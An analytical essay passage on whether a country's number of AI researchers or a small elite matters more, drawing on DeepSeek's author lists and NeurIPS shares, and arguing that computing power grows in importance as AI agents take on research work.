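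But selection can cancel out that advantage. The smaller pool would also contain about 40 exceptional people if its average were about 0.35 standard deviations higher. A country that attracts strong researchers worldwide could plausibly have such an edge, so a threefold lead in headcount doesn't guarantee more exceptional people.

DeepSeek's author lists also support the case that a small elite matters. Its seven foundational papers have 356 authors in total, about 1% of China's 30,000 active researchers, and only 31 people worked on all seven. National counts give every researcher equal weight, so when Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, returned from America, he would have added only one to China's total.

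Moves by a few researchers have changed the field before. According to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, AI research began shifting from universities to technology companies when a professor sold a startup to Google and moved there with two graduate students.

An elite team doesn't need famous members, however. The Decoder reports that an earlier edition of the Hoover study found fairly even ability across DeepSeek's core team, whereas a few very highly cited people stood out at OpenAI. A country with many good researchers may find it easier to build a team like DeepSeek's, even if few of them are famous.

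Small teams also depend on the larger field for published methods and for recruits from universities, which train far more people than any lab could hire. The names on a DeepSeek paper don't include the professors who taught its researchers or the people whose work they built on, so dividing 356 by 30,000 makes the elite look more self-sufficient than it is.

The evidence fits the elite view better when the question is who builds the best model. Europe has many researchers but few leading models, while companies with a few hundred contributors have reached the frontier or come close. Once a country has enough researchers to staff several strong labs, more computing power would probably improve its best model more than additional researchers would.

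The number of people with AI skills matters more for how widely a country can use AI. A hospital or car factory that wants to adapt an existing model needs competent engineers, but they don't have to be among the few people who could have invented it. Ellis reports that 156 Chinese institutions each published more than 50 AI papers in 2024, so China's expertise extends well beyond a few famous universities and companies.

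### When AI does part of the research

AI systems do a growing share of the research at leading labs, and counts of people don't include that work. Labs can add AI agents much faster than universities can train doctoral students, but every agent needs computing power.

This could reverse a small lead in headcount. Suppose the 37% of NeurIPS authors at Chinese organizations and the 32% at American ones represent 37 and 32 units of research work. If AI added 32 units in America but only 16 in China because of a chip shortage, America would lead by 64 to 53. These numbers are only illustrative, but the more work AI does, the more the result depends on chips rather than people.

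Open-weight models limit the advantage, because any lab with enough chips can use them to run agents only a few months behind the best. People still choose which questions to study and check the results, and a large workforce may help with both. If AI takes over more of that work too, the computing power available to each country's researchers will become a better predictor of how good its best models are than the number of researchers.
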